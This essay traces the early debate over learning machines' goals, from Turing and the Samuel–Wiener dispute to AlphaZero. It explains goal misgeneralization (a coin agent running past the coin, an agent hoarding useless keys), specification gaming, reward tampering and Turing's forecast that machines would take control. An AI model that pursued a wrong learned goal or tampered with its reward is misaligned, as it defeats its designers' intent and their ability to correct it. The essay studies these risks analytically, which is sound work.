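# Should Machines That Learn from Scratch Be Feared? The Early Debate over Machine Goals

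## Learning agents and their goals: the basic ideas

A learning agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and changes its behaviour based on the results. Since 1950, mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have argued over whether such a program, given only a measure of success, could come to act against the people who built it. For much of that time few such programs existed, though an early one was Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which improved by playing against itself.

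David Silver, a leading researcher on the game-playing programs of the AI company DeepMind, left in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that investors valued at $5 billion that April. Its stated mission is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company intends to get there by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its trainer sets. Language models, by contrast, start from a vast amount of human-written text. Silver has long argued, according to Fortune (2026), that only learning from experience could produce a machine that surpasses human knowledge.

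### Observation, action, reward

A robot vacuum cleaner that learns its job is a simple example of a learning agent. Its designers decide what it can sense (dust, bumps, battery charge) and what it can do (drive, turn, return to the dock). They also decide how it is scored, such as one point for each gram of dust and minus fifty if the battery dies. These points are the reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing and that training increases. Several times a second, the program reads its sensors, picks an action and receives a reward, which may be zero.

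The difficulty is that the number often arrives long after the action that earned it. A flat battery at noon may be the fault of a turn the robot took at ten to twelve. Many learning programs deal with this by keeping an estimate, for each situation, of the total reward still to come, and correcting the estimate after every step:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (what followed − old estimate)

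"What followed" is the reward just received plus the estimate for the situation the agent has reached. Suppose the program rates "battery low, far from the dock" at 10 points, carries on cleaning, and loses 50 when the battery dies. With a step size of one tenth, the estimate falls from 10 to 4. After a second flat battery, it falls to −1.4. This in turn lowers the estimates for the situations that lead there, and after enough failures the program rates returning to the dock early as the best choice. To find that out, it has to try actions it currently rates as poor, so designers usually make it act at random some of the time.

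Chess shows how far this differs from ordinary programming. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compares two opposite kinds of program. Stockfish, a computer chess champion of 2016, contained decades of human advice. It scored each position by adding up weighted features that experts had chosen, such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. It also had a book of openings and a table of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces and some with seven.

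DeepMind's program AlphaZero was given the rules of chess and a score at the end of each game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), but its code contained nothing about keeping the king safe. A neural network with random initial settings took a position as input and produced a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. A search procedure used both to look ahead and choose a move. Training then shifted the prediction toward the actual result, and the probabilities toward the moves that the search had rated highly. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, at a minute a move, it won 28 and drew the rest.

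### How much is "from scratch"?

Silver and colleagues described this as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the description overstated. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the abilities of any mind, natural or artificial, as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing the world, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and almost no *a*. No machine can be completely blank, because every learning method generalises from its experience in a particular way. No single way suits all problems, so choosing a method means making an assumption about the task.

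Learning from scratch therefore means learning by trial and error without human examples or hand-written strategy, and the phrase leaves open how much else the designers supplied. They can build in any of the following, or leave some of it to learning:

- The rules. AlphaZero used an exact copy of them to look ahead. Its successor MuZero planned with a model of the game that it had learned from play, and according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) it still matched the superhuman standard in chess and Go.
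- The senses and controls. AlphaZero received the chessboard as a stack of grids, with separate grids for each kind of piece, and chose among 4,672 encoded moves. DeepMind's Atari agent, which learned video games from the pixels and the score, started with less, and Marcus counted it as closer to a blank slate than the Go programs.
- The design of the network and the search. DeepMind's programmers wrote AlphaZero's look-ahead procedure by hand. They also wired its network so that it could recognise a pattern of pieces wherever on the board the pattern appeared.
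- The learning rule, meaning the formula that turns experience into changed behaviour. People usually write it. DiscoRL, a system of 2025, discovered its own, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) credits that rule with matching or beating human-designed ones on several sets of games.
- The reward. In all of these systems people decided what would count as success.

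Domain knowledge means facts or rules about one task, such as how a knight moves in chess. AlphaZero had some, which its makers listed in five points at the end of their paper. The dispute with Marcus is mostly over whether it is still fair to call AlphaZero a "blank slate."

### Three senses of "its own goals"

If people always supply a machine's reward, whether it can have goals other than theirs depends on what "its own goals" means. The phrase is used in at least three ways.

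In the mildest case, the machine finds its own subgoals. A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is anything an agent pursues because it helps to reach something else. The vacuum cleaner's designers gave it no points for docking, but it learned to dock because it can't collect dust with a dead battery. Every capable learning agent has subgoals. They become worrying when the same subgoal, such as staying switched on, would serve almost any goal.

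In a second sense, the machine ends up with a learned goal, which it actually pursues after training, that differs from the given goal, which its designers wrote down. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game in which it dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned exactly the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

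Langosco and colleagues give a test for whether a program that misses the coin is pursuing a different goal or has simply failed, in which case talk of a goal would add nothing. The test compares how probable the agent's behaviour in the new setting would be from a program pursuing some reward with how probable it would be from an arbitrary program with no goal. If the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first probability is higher on average, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. "Goal" in this sense describes behaviour and does not imply wishes or awareness. The same behaviour can also fit more than one goal. The coin agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and the experimenters needed further trials before they could favour "go right".

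In another of their experiments, an agent seemed to learn a subgoal as a goal in its own right. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it made sense to pick up every one. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

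Neither agent had a badly written objective. That is a separate problem, and it can lead to specification gaming, where an agent scores well on the stated objective without doing what its designers meant. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Reward-seeking is a third problem, where an agent pursues the reward or the grader's approval itself. A vacuum cleaner would be reward-seeking if it learned to jam its own dust meter at the top of the scale.

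In the third sense, familiar from films, a machine freely chooses its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. The loop of observation, action and reward includes no such choice. The reward comes from outside the agent, and the standard theory assumes the agent cannot alter it at will.

Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words in different senses. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* (2018), held that machines are unlikely to turn on people because "they have no will of their own". If this means that machines lack free choice, the programs described above give little reason to disagree. He also granted that learning programs have great freedom in how they reach a goal, which concedes the point about subgoals. But he argued that the goals themselves stay fixed while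 the machine improves, because training discards any solution that makes no progress toward them. The coin agent is a counterexample. Running to the right reached the coin on every training level, so training did not discard it. The written goal never changed, but the agent pursued something else. Langosco and colleagues warn that rewarding a goal does not guarantee that an agent will learn it, and they can be right even if Domingos is right that machines have no will.

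### Four claims inside one fear

The fear that a learning machine will turn on its makers combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The machine becomes more able than its makers.
2. Its goals differ from theirs.
3. It acts on the difference.
4. They cannot correct it in time.

Domingos answered each point. He argued that progress in AI will level off because physics limits what any computer can do. He also argued that people program the machine's goals, that a machine is no more likely to turn against its owners than your hand is to slap your face, and that people can check the results.

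His first answer is the weakest. Physical laws limit machine ability, but they give no reason to expect that limit to be at the human level. Machines have already passed that level in particular fields. AlphaZero surpassed its makers at chess within hours, and in November 2026 mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Such ability can still be narrow, since DeepMind had to train a new copy of AlphaZero for each game.

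The coin experiment tests the second claim directly. Its method is general. Researchers find a situation in which the given goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions, then watch which goal the agent follows. A difference in goals can still be harmless, so the third claim needs separate support. The coin agent could run and jump, and its mistake made it miss a coin. A chess program's moves affect only the board. How much harm a wrong goal can do depends heavily on which actions the designers make available and whether the agent can find more.

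The evidence on correction is mixed. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for it. The fix was easy, but they knew what to look for and could restart the game as often as they liked. Someone who checked the agent only on levels like those it had trained on, which is the natural way to check, would have seen it collect the coin every time.

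The claims are also not independent. A more able machine usually makes fewer mistakes, but if its goal is wrong, added ability can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using a model of the world and a flawed measure of success. Improving the model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. A machine of modest ability can also do damage, so the second and third claims matter even if the first is false. Only the catastrophic version of the fear requires all four. People who expect co-evolution, in which humans and machines change each other through continued interaction, would add that the makers' own goals may also change.

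The main cases, in order of date, are these:

- 1950–1952: Alan Turing's proposal for a machine that learns as a child does, and his forecast that machines would take control.
- 1959–1981: Samuel's checkers program, and his quarrel over it with the mathematician Norbert Wiener.
- 1962 onward: the statistician I. J. Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines, with the objections to it.
- 2001–2013: two exchanges over whether a machine driven by reward would turn against people.
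- 2013–2017: DeepMind's Atari and Go programs. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, ranks 15 March 2016, when AlphaGo completed a 4–1 win over the Go professional Lee Sedol, as an important day "in the history of intelligence, period".
- 2014–2016: the argument in public, as scientists and businesspeople took sides.
- 2019: the dispute between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell over whether machines would protect themselves.

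## Turing's teachable machine and his forecast that machines would take control, 1950–1952

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, turned to learning machines partly because writing programs by hand was so slow. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed what is now called the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He doubted that a machine would need more than a billion binary digits of storage to do well at it. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that pace would have needed about fifty years to write that much, even if they discarded nothing.

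Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead, and then educating it. He supposed that a newborn's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, the program could be short, and teaching would supply the rest. He did not expect the first design to be right. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to fix it.

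Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through rewards and punishments. A punishment signal would make the events just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward signal would make them more likely. These definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings. He noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". Turing therefore wanted a second channel, for orders in a symbolic language. The machine would learn to obey these orders through rewards and punishments, which the teacher would then need far less often.

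Turing's machine would not learn from scratch as AlphaZero did, because a person would choose its lessons, mark its work and tell it things. Turing also left open whether to build in a complete system of logic. But nobody would write the machine's finished behaviour, so he concluded that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing had already taught one such machine a few things, but he considered the teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

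### The lecture to the '51 Society

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk to the '51 Society in Manchester in about 1951, Turing (1951) described how the inside of such a machine might work. Accounts differ on whether the public heard the talk. *The '51 Society* was a BBC discussion programme, made at the broadcaster's Manchester studio, in which a guest spoke and a panel responded. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, places the lecture on that programme. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, calls it a BBC broadcast but gives no date.

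Turing probably wrote the lecture *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* for the radio programme, but it is not certain that the BBC transmitted it. The archive at King's College, Cambridge, catalogues it only as a lecture to the society, whereas its entry for Turing's *Can digital computers think?* records a broadcast on 15 May 1951. The lecture is also absent from the list in Jones's *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (2016), which covers the BBC talks on computers and brains from 1946 to 1956 that he knew of and whose texts survive. *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum, mentions two Turing broadcasts, in May 1951 and January 1952.

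The machine he described has a typewriter keyboard and no hands or feet, so it spends most of its time on games such as chess, Go and possibly bridge. It works like this:

1. A memory lists, in order of time, every remark made to the machine or by it and every move it has played.
2. "Indexes of experiences" point into the memory. One might list words alphabetically, with the times at which they occurred. Another might list patterns of stones on a Go board.
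3. When the machine has to choose, it looks up features of the present situation in the indexes. It finds what it did in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad.
4. If the past cases disagree, it follows some crude rule at first, such as taking the choice with the most votes in its favour. Much later in its education it might work out a better rule for itself.
5. Two keys, which the schoolmaster presses, stand for pleasure and pain. They give "good" and "bad" their first meaning.

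Suppose the machine has to bid or pass at bridge, and it uses its indexes to find seven similar hands. It bid on four, three of which turned out well, and passed on three, one of which turned out well. Bidding wins the vote by three to one, and the result of this hand goes into the memory as an eighth case. The method depends heavily on what counts as similar, and on that point Turing said only that the machine might add new kinds of index as it went along.

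Turing wanted the schoolmaster to have no detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. A separate mechanic could repair the machine, and could return it to an earlier state if it seemed to be malfunctioning, but could not take part in the teaching. Turing separated the roles to prevent fraud, since a teacher who knew the mechanism could arrange the lessons to build a structure planned in advance. Turing thought this "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". He would not have enforced the rule during early experiments.

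The last component was a tape of random digits, with 0 and 1 in equal quantities, which the machine would use in making its choices. Turing had defended random search in his 1950 paper. For example, to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, you can try numbers in order or pick them at random until you hit 81. Random picking needs no record of what you have tried, and it can't get stuck in a long stretch with no solutions.

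The tape had another use, because an experimenter could fake it. Suppose the experimenter overrides the tape at ten two-way choices, picks the better branch each time, and ends up with an impressive machine. How much of the success is due to the experimenter? An honest tape has one chance in two of agreeing with each pick, so it agrees with all ten with probability

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

About one unaided machine in 1,024 would therefore develop as far, or more if other sequences of choices lead to the same point. With twenty faked choices, the figure is about one in a million. Turing admitted that the calculation could not be exact, because "degree of development" is a matter of opinion and the faked machine might also have been lucky in the choices that were not faked.

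### The schoolmaster's anger

Turing expected such a machine to learn to treat things other than the two keys as good or bad. If the schoolmaster often typed an angry remark just before pressing the pain key, the index of words would link those remarks to a long run of bad outcomes. Moves that had drawn such remarks would then lose votes, even if the schoolmaster had not pressed the key on those occasions. In time the machine would recognise some expressions of anger as so ominous that it could never overlook them, and the schoolmaster would no longer need to "apply the cane".

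The designer built in the machine's aversion to one key, but the machine learned its aversion to anger through training, and a schoolmaster with different habits would have taught it a different aversion. The lecture is therefore an early account of how a machine could acquire a goal that nobody wrote into it. In a BBC talk in June 1950, quoted by Jones, the physicist Donald MacKay had said that a computer's purposes are "those specified by the designer". He could have replied that avoiding anger is only a subgoal, since the machine avoids anger in order to avoid pain.

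That reply works as long as anger and pain go together. Turing left open how the machine represents anger, and this determines what happens when the schoolmaster stops using the key. If the machine treats anger only as a forecast of pain, anger should gradually lose its force, provided the machine meets enough unpunished anger to learn that pain no longer follows. If it records anger in its memory as bad in itself, anger can go on shaping its behaviour without the key. Turing's remark about the cane suggests the second reading but is not conclusive. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained showed much the same pattern when it went on hoarding useless keys.

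Turing presented all this as a convenience for the teacher and did not ask what else it might lead to. A machine can avoid angry remarks by playing well, but also by sticking to openings the schoolmaster likes or by not mentioning its blunders. A schoolmaster who sees only the typed output might be unable to tell which the machine had learned.

### From ability to control

Turing ended the lecture by assuming "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible and asking what would follow. He expected religious opposition, and more from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He said they were probably wrong about that, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand the machines. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could grow cleverer by talking among themselves. "At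 some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, in the way described in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), that 1872 novel imagines humans and machines evolving together.

The design Turing had just described gives some support to the assumption that the machines are possible, but it was only a sketch. In 1950 he had conceded that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

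In the lecture, Turing calls it "probable" that machines would soon overtake people, but gives no argument for this. His other writings and talks add a little support. In 1950 he noted that some computer parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He also compared minds to atomic piles. Most minds, given an idea, produce less than one idea in return, but a few produce a whole theory, and he suggested that a machine might be built to do the same. He admitted that this was not a convincing argument. In 1952 he suggested that learning would snowball, since each thing learned makes the next one easier. These points make fast progress plausible, but they don't show that it would continue past the human level. I. J. Good later proposed a mechanism for that, a machine that designs better machines.

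The points about death and conversation are stronger. The mechanic in Turing's scheme can restore the machine to an earlier state, so a breakdown need not destroy what it has learned. AlphaZero later became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, although chess has exact rules that settle who won and most conversations don't. But the ability to restore a machine also helps the people in charge of it, because they can return it to an earlier state if its education goes wrong.

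The step to control is the weakest. Turing's "therefore" would follow only if the machines sought control or people gave it to them, and if nobody could prevent it or take control back. He argued for none of this. Great ability doesn't bring power by itself, and his machine could only type. The two keys might have supplied a motive, since a machine that acts to avoid pain would benefit from controlling the person who presses the pain key, but he did not make that argument. His words fit a gradual handover at least as well as a seizure of power. People who spend their days trying to keep up with the machines' advice may end up simply following it, though this also assumes that they would act on advice they could no longer check.

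In his talk of 15 May, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) was more careful on this point. He allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought humanity would still feel greatly humbled. Pigs or rats might also overtake us in theory, he said, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years. The danger from machines, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote". He described mainly a threat to human pride and left open whether people could keep control.

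Gonçalves reads both endings as satire with a serious point. In his view, Turing was mocking intellectuals who would give up independent thought to protect their position, and hoped that machines would mechanize their privileged work. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) adds that Turing's distrust of machines controlled by a few people may have helped to motivate the child machine. Satire explains the jokes about intellectuals, but the forecast could still be serious, and Gonçalves himself thinks Turing believed such machines were possible. But the hope of spreading power among people is hard to reconcile with a prediction that machines would eventually hold it.

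### On the radio

The May talk was the third of five by British computer pioneers on the Third Programme, the BBC's network for serious music, literature and talks. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) shows three of the speakers disagreeing over a remark attributed to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to perform. If that is true, a machine could hardly turn against its makers unless somebody had worked out how to make it do so.

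Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, accepted the remark. He said the machine blindly carries out instructions that a programmer has thought out in detail. Max Newman, the professor of mathematics at Manchester, had reservations, because even the person who writes a program of moderate length can't always predict the course of the calculation. Turing rejected the remark. He agreed that a machine does only what we order, but said we need not know what the consequences of our orders will be, just as someone can plant a seed and have it grow without understanding germination. This answers Hartree, but it establishes only that machines can surprise us. It doesn't show that they pursue goals, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too and has none.

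The question of what a machine might pursue came up the following January in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a discussion that the BBC broadcast on the 14th and repeated on the 23rd. The other speakers were Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon, and Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, who led the conversation. Jefferson had already opposed the idea that machines could think in a 1949 lecture, where he said, "When we hear it said that wireless valves think, we may despair of language."

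*Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) recounts a discussion among Turing, Jefferson and Newman. When Turing described his teaching experiments and the frequent intervention they required, Jefferson asked whether Turing or the machine had been learning, and Turing said both had. Jefferson also could not imagine a machine announcing that it disliked a program and would have nothing to do with it. Newman replied that if he wrote a routine that produced those words, Jefferson would call it a childish trick. Jefferson then said he wanted the machine to reject the problem because the problem offended it. He argued that people are essentially chemical machines, driven by emotion and inherited tastes, while a computer has "no genes, no pedigrees".

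Newman was right that a printed refusal would prove little. Jefferson's demand is also the wrong test for anyone worried about control, because he was asking for a feeling, and a machine can work against its makers' wishes without one, as the coin agent did when it ran past the coin. In *Can Machines Think?*, the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays argued that human thinking is closely tied to feeling and will. That may be a reason not to call what a machine does "thinking", but it is little help in predicting what the machine will do.

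Braithwaite's objection was more directly about goals. People learn from experience in general, he said, and what they attend to depends on their interests, which come from appetites, desires and instincts. A machine might need some equivalent before it could learn in the same way. He wondered whether it would also need tantrums, since these serve a purpose in humans. Turing did not intend to teach a machine to throw "temperamental scenes", but he thought something of the kind would probably appear as a by-product of genuine teaching, and that the teacher should curb it.

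The panel took the matter no further. Turing guessed that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance in his test with no questions barred, and the panel went on to argue about what should count as thinking. When Newman reminded Braithwaite of his point about appetites, Braithwaite stood by it but said that "the problems raised by a machine having appetites are not properly our concern today".

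## Samuel's checkers program and his dispute with Wiener, 1959–1981

Turing's learning machine hardly got beyond a sketch, but Arthur Samuel, an American electrical engineer, built one that worked and published a full account of it in July 1959. By December the mathematician Norbert Wiener was using it as evidence that machines could escape human control. Samuel thought Wiener was badly wrong, and he was still arguing the point in 1981.

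The program began as a publicity stunt. In the late 1940s the University of Illinois had $110,000 for a computer, which was far too little. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) recalled that he and his colleagues planned to attract more money by quickly building a small machine, programming it to play checkers, and having it beat the winner of a championship match in a neighbouring town the next spring. "How naive can one be?" he asked. Nearly two years later he had a program, but Illinois still had no computer. He took the idea to IBM, which did not like its engineers wasting company time on checkers. Samuel added learning to make the project look more respectable, and he got computer time by offering the program as a test for new machines. One night he kept four of them running learning experiments.

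### How the program played

In checkers, or draughts, each side starts with 12 men, which move diagonally forward and capture by jumping. A man that reaches the far side becomes a king and can also move backward. A player who cannot move loses. Exploring every line of play would mean examining about 10⁴⁰ moves, so a program has to judge positions long before the end of the game. The version that Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described took about 30 seconds over each move:

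1. It generated every legal move, every reply, and so on, to a depth of at least three moves. Where a capture was pending it looked further, up to 20 moves, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces is misleading.
2. It scored the positions it had reached by adding up features of the board, such as the difference in pieces, each multiplied by a weight.
3. It worked backward from those scores, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program, and made the move with the best result on that assumption.

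Samuel gave the program two ways to improve. The simpler was to save positions from its games, along with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. If a later search reached a saved position after three moves, the saved score already reflected three more, so the program had in effect searched six moves ahead. Its tape held about 53,000 positions. To keep the number down, Samuel imitated human forgetting. Each saved position aged as play went on, each use halved its age, and the program deleted any position that got too old.

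With memory alone, the program had nothing to guide it towards finishing a game it was winning. Two kings against one is nearly always a win, so once it had stored all these positions as won, it scored every move equally. Samuel solved this by slightly reducing a score for each move it was carried back through the search, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one and a slow defeat higher than a quick one. He called this a sense of direction, and said that several early attempts at learning had failed without it.

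### Adjusting the weights

The more ambitious method changed the weights. Samuel ran two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights about 20 times in an average game, while Beta's stayed fixed until the game ended. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, Samuel assumed that it was on the wrong track, and the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero.

Alpha had to evaluate its weights before the game ended, so it compared two scores. It calculated the first directly from the current position. After it had moved and the opponent had replied, it calculated the second by searching ahead from the new position. The second score was usually more reliable because the search reached further into the game, so when the two disagreed, Alpha treated the first as wrong.

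Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that Alpha uses just two adjustable features. Mobility is how many more moves it has available than its opponent, with a weight of 8. Centre control has a weight of 4. The pieces are even, mobility is +1 and centre control is −1, so the direct score is

8 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 4

After the next pair of moves, the search returns a score of 12. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is 12 − 4 = +8, so the first score was apparently too low. Mobility had raised that score, which was the right direction, and centre control had lowered it.

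For each feature the program kept a record, between −1 and +1, of how well the feature's sign had agreed with delta's sign in the past:

new record = old record + (result − old record) / N

The result is +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. N grows with use from 16 to a maximum of 256, so the record of a well-tested feature changes more slowly than that of a new one. If the records are 0.50 for mobility and 0.26 for centre control, and N is 16, agreement raises mobility to 0.53 and disagreement lowers centre control to 0.18.

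The weights depend on the ratio between the records. If one record is between one and two times another, its weight is twice as large. If it is between two and three times as large, its weight is four times as large, and so on. Here the ratio has gone from 1.9 to 2.9, so the weight of centre control drops from 4 to 2. Alpha would now score the original position at

8 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 6

which is closer to 12. This is the same idea as the vacuum cleaner's correction, in which a later estimate corrects an earlier one.

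The vacuum cleaner receives its reward from outside, but Alpha computes both of its scores itself, so it can make them agree without playing well. Samuel explained in a footnote that the program might keep only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Its early and late scores would then match perfectly but would not indicate who was winning.

He prevented this by fixing one feature by hand. The program always favored having more pieces than the opponent, with three men worth two kings, and learning could not change this term. Samuel called it "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them. The aim of checkers is to leave the opponent without a move, but the search rarely reached the end of the game, so Samuel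 used piece advantage as a substitute.

### How much it learned, and how well it played

Besides piece advantage, Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. A feature that repeatedly had the weakest record went to the back of a queue, and another took its place. Some features came loosely from what checkers experts say, and Samuel found others more or less by accident. He wanted the program to invent features but knew no satisfactory way to make it do so. He also wrote the search and the learning rule. But he did not tell the program which features mattered, how much, or even whether they were good or bad, and he refused to give it standard openings. So the program learned its weights by trial and error, but it relied on a list of features written by a person, which AlphaZero later did without.

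The first 28 games of self-play were erratic. At least 20 features held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. Play in the first seven games was extremely poor. By games 15 to 21, fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable", and by the end people were calling it a better-than-average player. It still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a corner.

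Samuel then fixed several faults. The opponent's blunders had been distorting Alpha's weights, because a blunder raises delta even when the original score was right. Alpha had also been crediting positions just before a spectacular capture instead of the quieter moves that had prepared it. In 28 more games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, and its weights were much steadier.

Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. This was a modest standard, since he was no expert at checkers. He also warned that he had not run enough games to show that the method would always be stable or find the best weights. In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut. But in 1967 Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a much improved version still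 could not outplay masters.

### Wiener's warning

Wiener was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He spoke about learning machines in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and the journal *Science* printed a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by urging his audience to reject entirely the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that a machine must therefore always remain under its maker's control. This belief adds a conclusion about safety to the remark attributed to Lovelace.

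Wiener used checkers as his counterexample. He said that after 10 to 20 hours of play, a learning program could beat the person who wrote it, using tactics and even weights that its author had not foreseen. He concluded that such machines escaped from their makers' "completely effective control". He described the program as reviewing its record of won and lost games, which is not quite how Alpha worked, but his argument does not depend on that detail.

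Wiener then argued that although people can probably come to understand any machine they make, they may do so too late. A machine that works much faster than its operators, even if it is no more intelligent than they are, can finish a task before they see what is wrong with it, just as a car can hit a wall before the driver reacts. The power to stop the machine is not enough, because the operators may not know when to use it. Wiener compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because their nerves do not signal the position of their limbs.

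He also argued that machines carry out the letter of an order. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a magic talisman to wish for £200, and receives it as compensation for the death of his son in a factory. Wiener's own examples were less supernatural:

- An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. It turns out so many unsaleable bottles that the owner may be bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.
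- A government uses a learning machine to decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The machine cannot learn from real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so it learns from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country.

Wiener concluded that people had better be "quite sure" that the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really desire. He also compared machines to slaves. Owners want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, he argued, but a slave cannot be completely both. A clever Greek slave must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master, and Wiener thought that more capable machines would bring a similar reversal closer.

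The checkers example supports a weaker conclusion than Wiener drew from it. Samuel lost games to his program, but he could stop it whenever he liked and restore earlier settings by hand if the learning went wrong. He could no longer predict the program's moves. That matters if an unexpected move can do damage, but checkers is an unusually safe setting for one.

The bottle factory goes wrong because the order left something out and nobody checked the result. Speed has little to do with it, since the bottles pile up for months in a warehouse that the owner could visit at any time. The war machine is a better example because it combines a badly chosen objective with an irreversible action.

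Wiener's comparison with slavery is harder to justify. A slave has interests of his own, and therefore a motive to evade his master's control. Wiener had not shown that machines would have such a motive, and his folk tales suggest the opposite danger, a servant that follows orders exactly. On one reading, the comparison and the tales are consistent because a servant's cleverness weakens the master's control even without resentment. A servant who can find new ways of doing a job is useful only if the order leaves the method open, and the more the order leaves open, the less it determines what the servant will do.

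### "A machine is not a genie"

Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine works by magic or has a will. He wrote that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". Anyone who thinks otherwise, he said, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

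Even if Samuel was right that machines have no will, the factory in Wiener's example would still make too many bottles. Wiener's argument about orders requires only a machine that does what its program specifies and a person who specified the wrong thing. Samuel's reply treats the programmer's intentions as identical to the specification. The factory owner intended to make money but specified maximum productivity, and all the harm comes from that difference. Samuel had dealt with a similar difference in his own program. He wanted scores that predicted who would win, and he saw that his learning rule, on its own, might produce scores that only counted squares.

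Samuel also concedes something when he refers to "subsidiary intentions", which are subgoals. In 1959 he had described the features with small weights as measuring "intermediate goals" that led toward the larger ones. The program came to favour mobility, for instance, because mobility tended to lead to a gain in pieces. But a subgoal can still be harmful even if it comes from the programmer's instructions. For example, a machine that sacrifices its own country to win a war game on points has correctly derived that plan from the objective it received.

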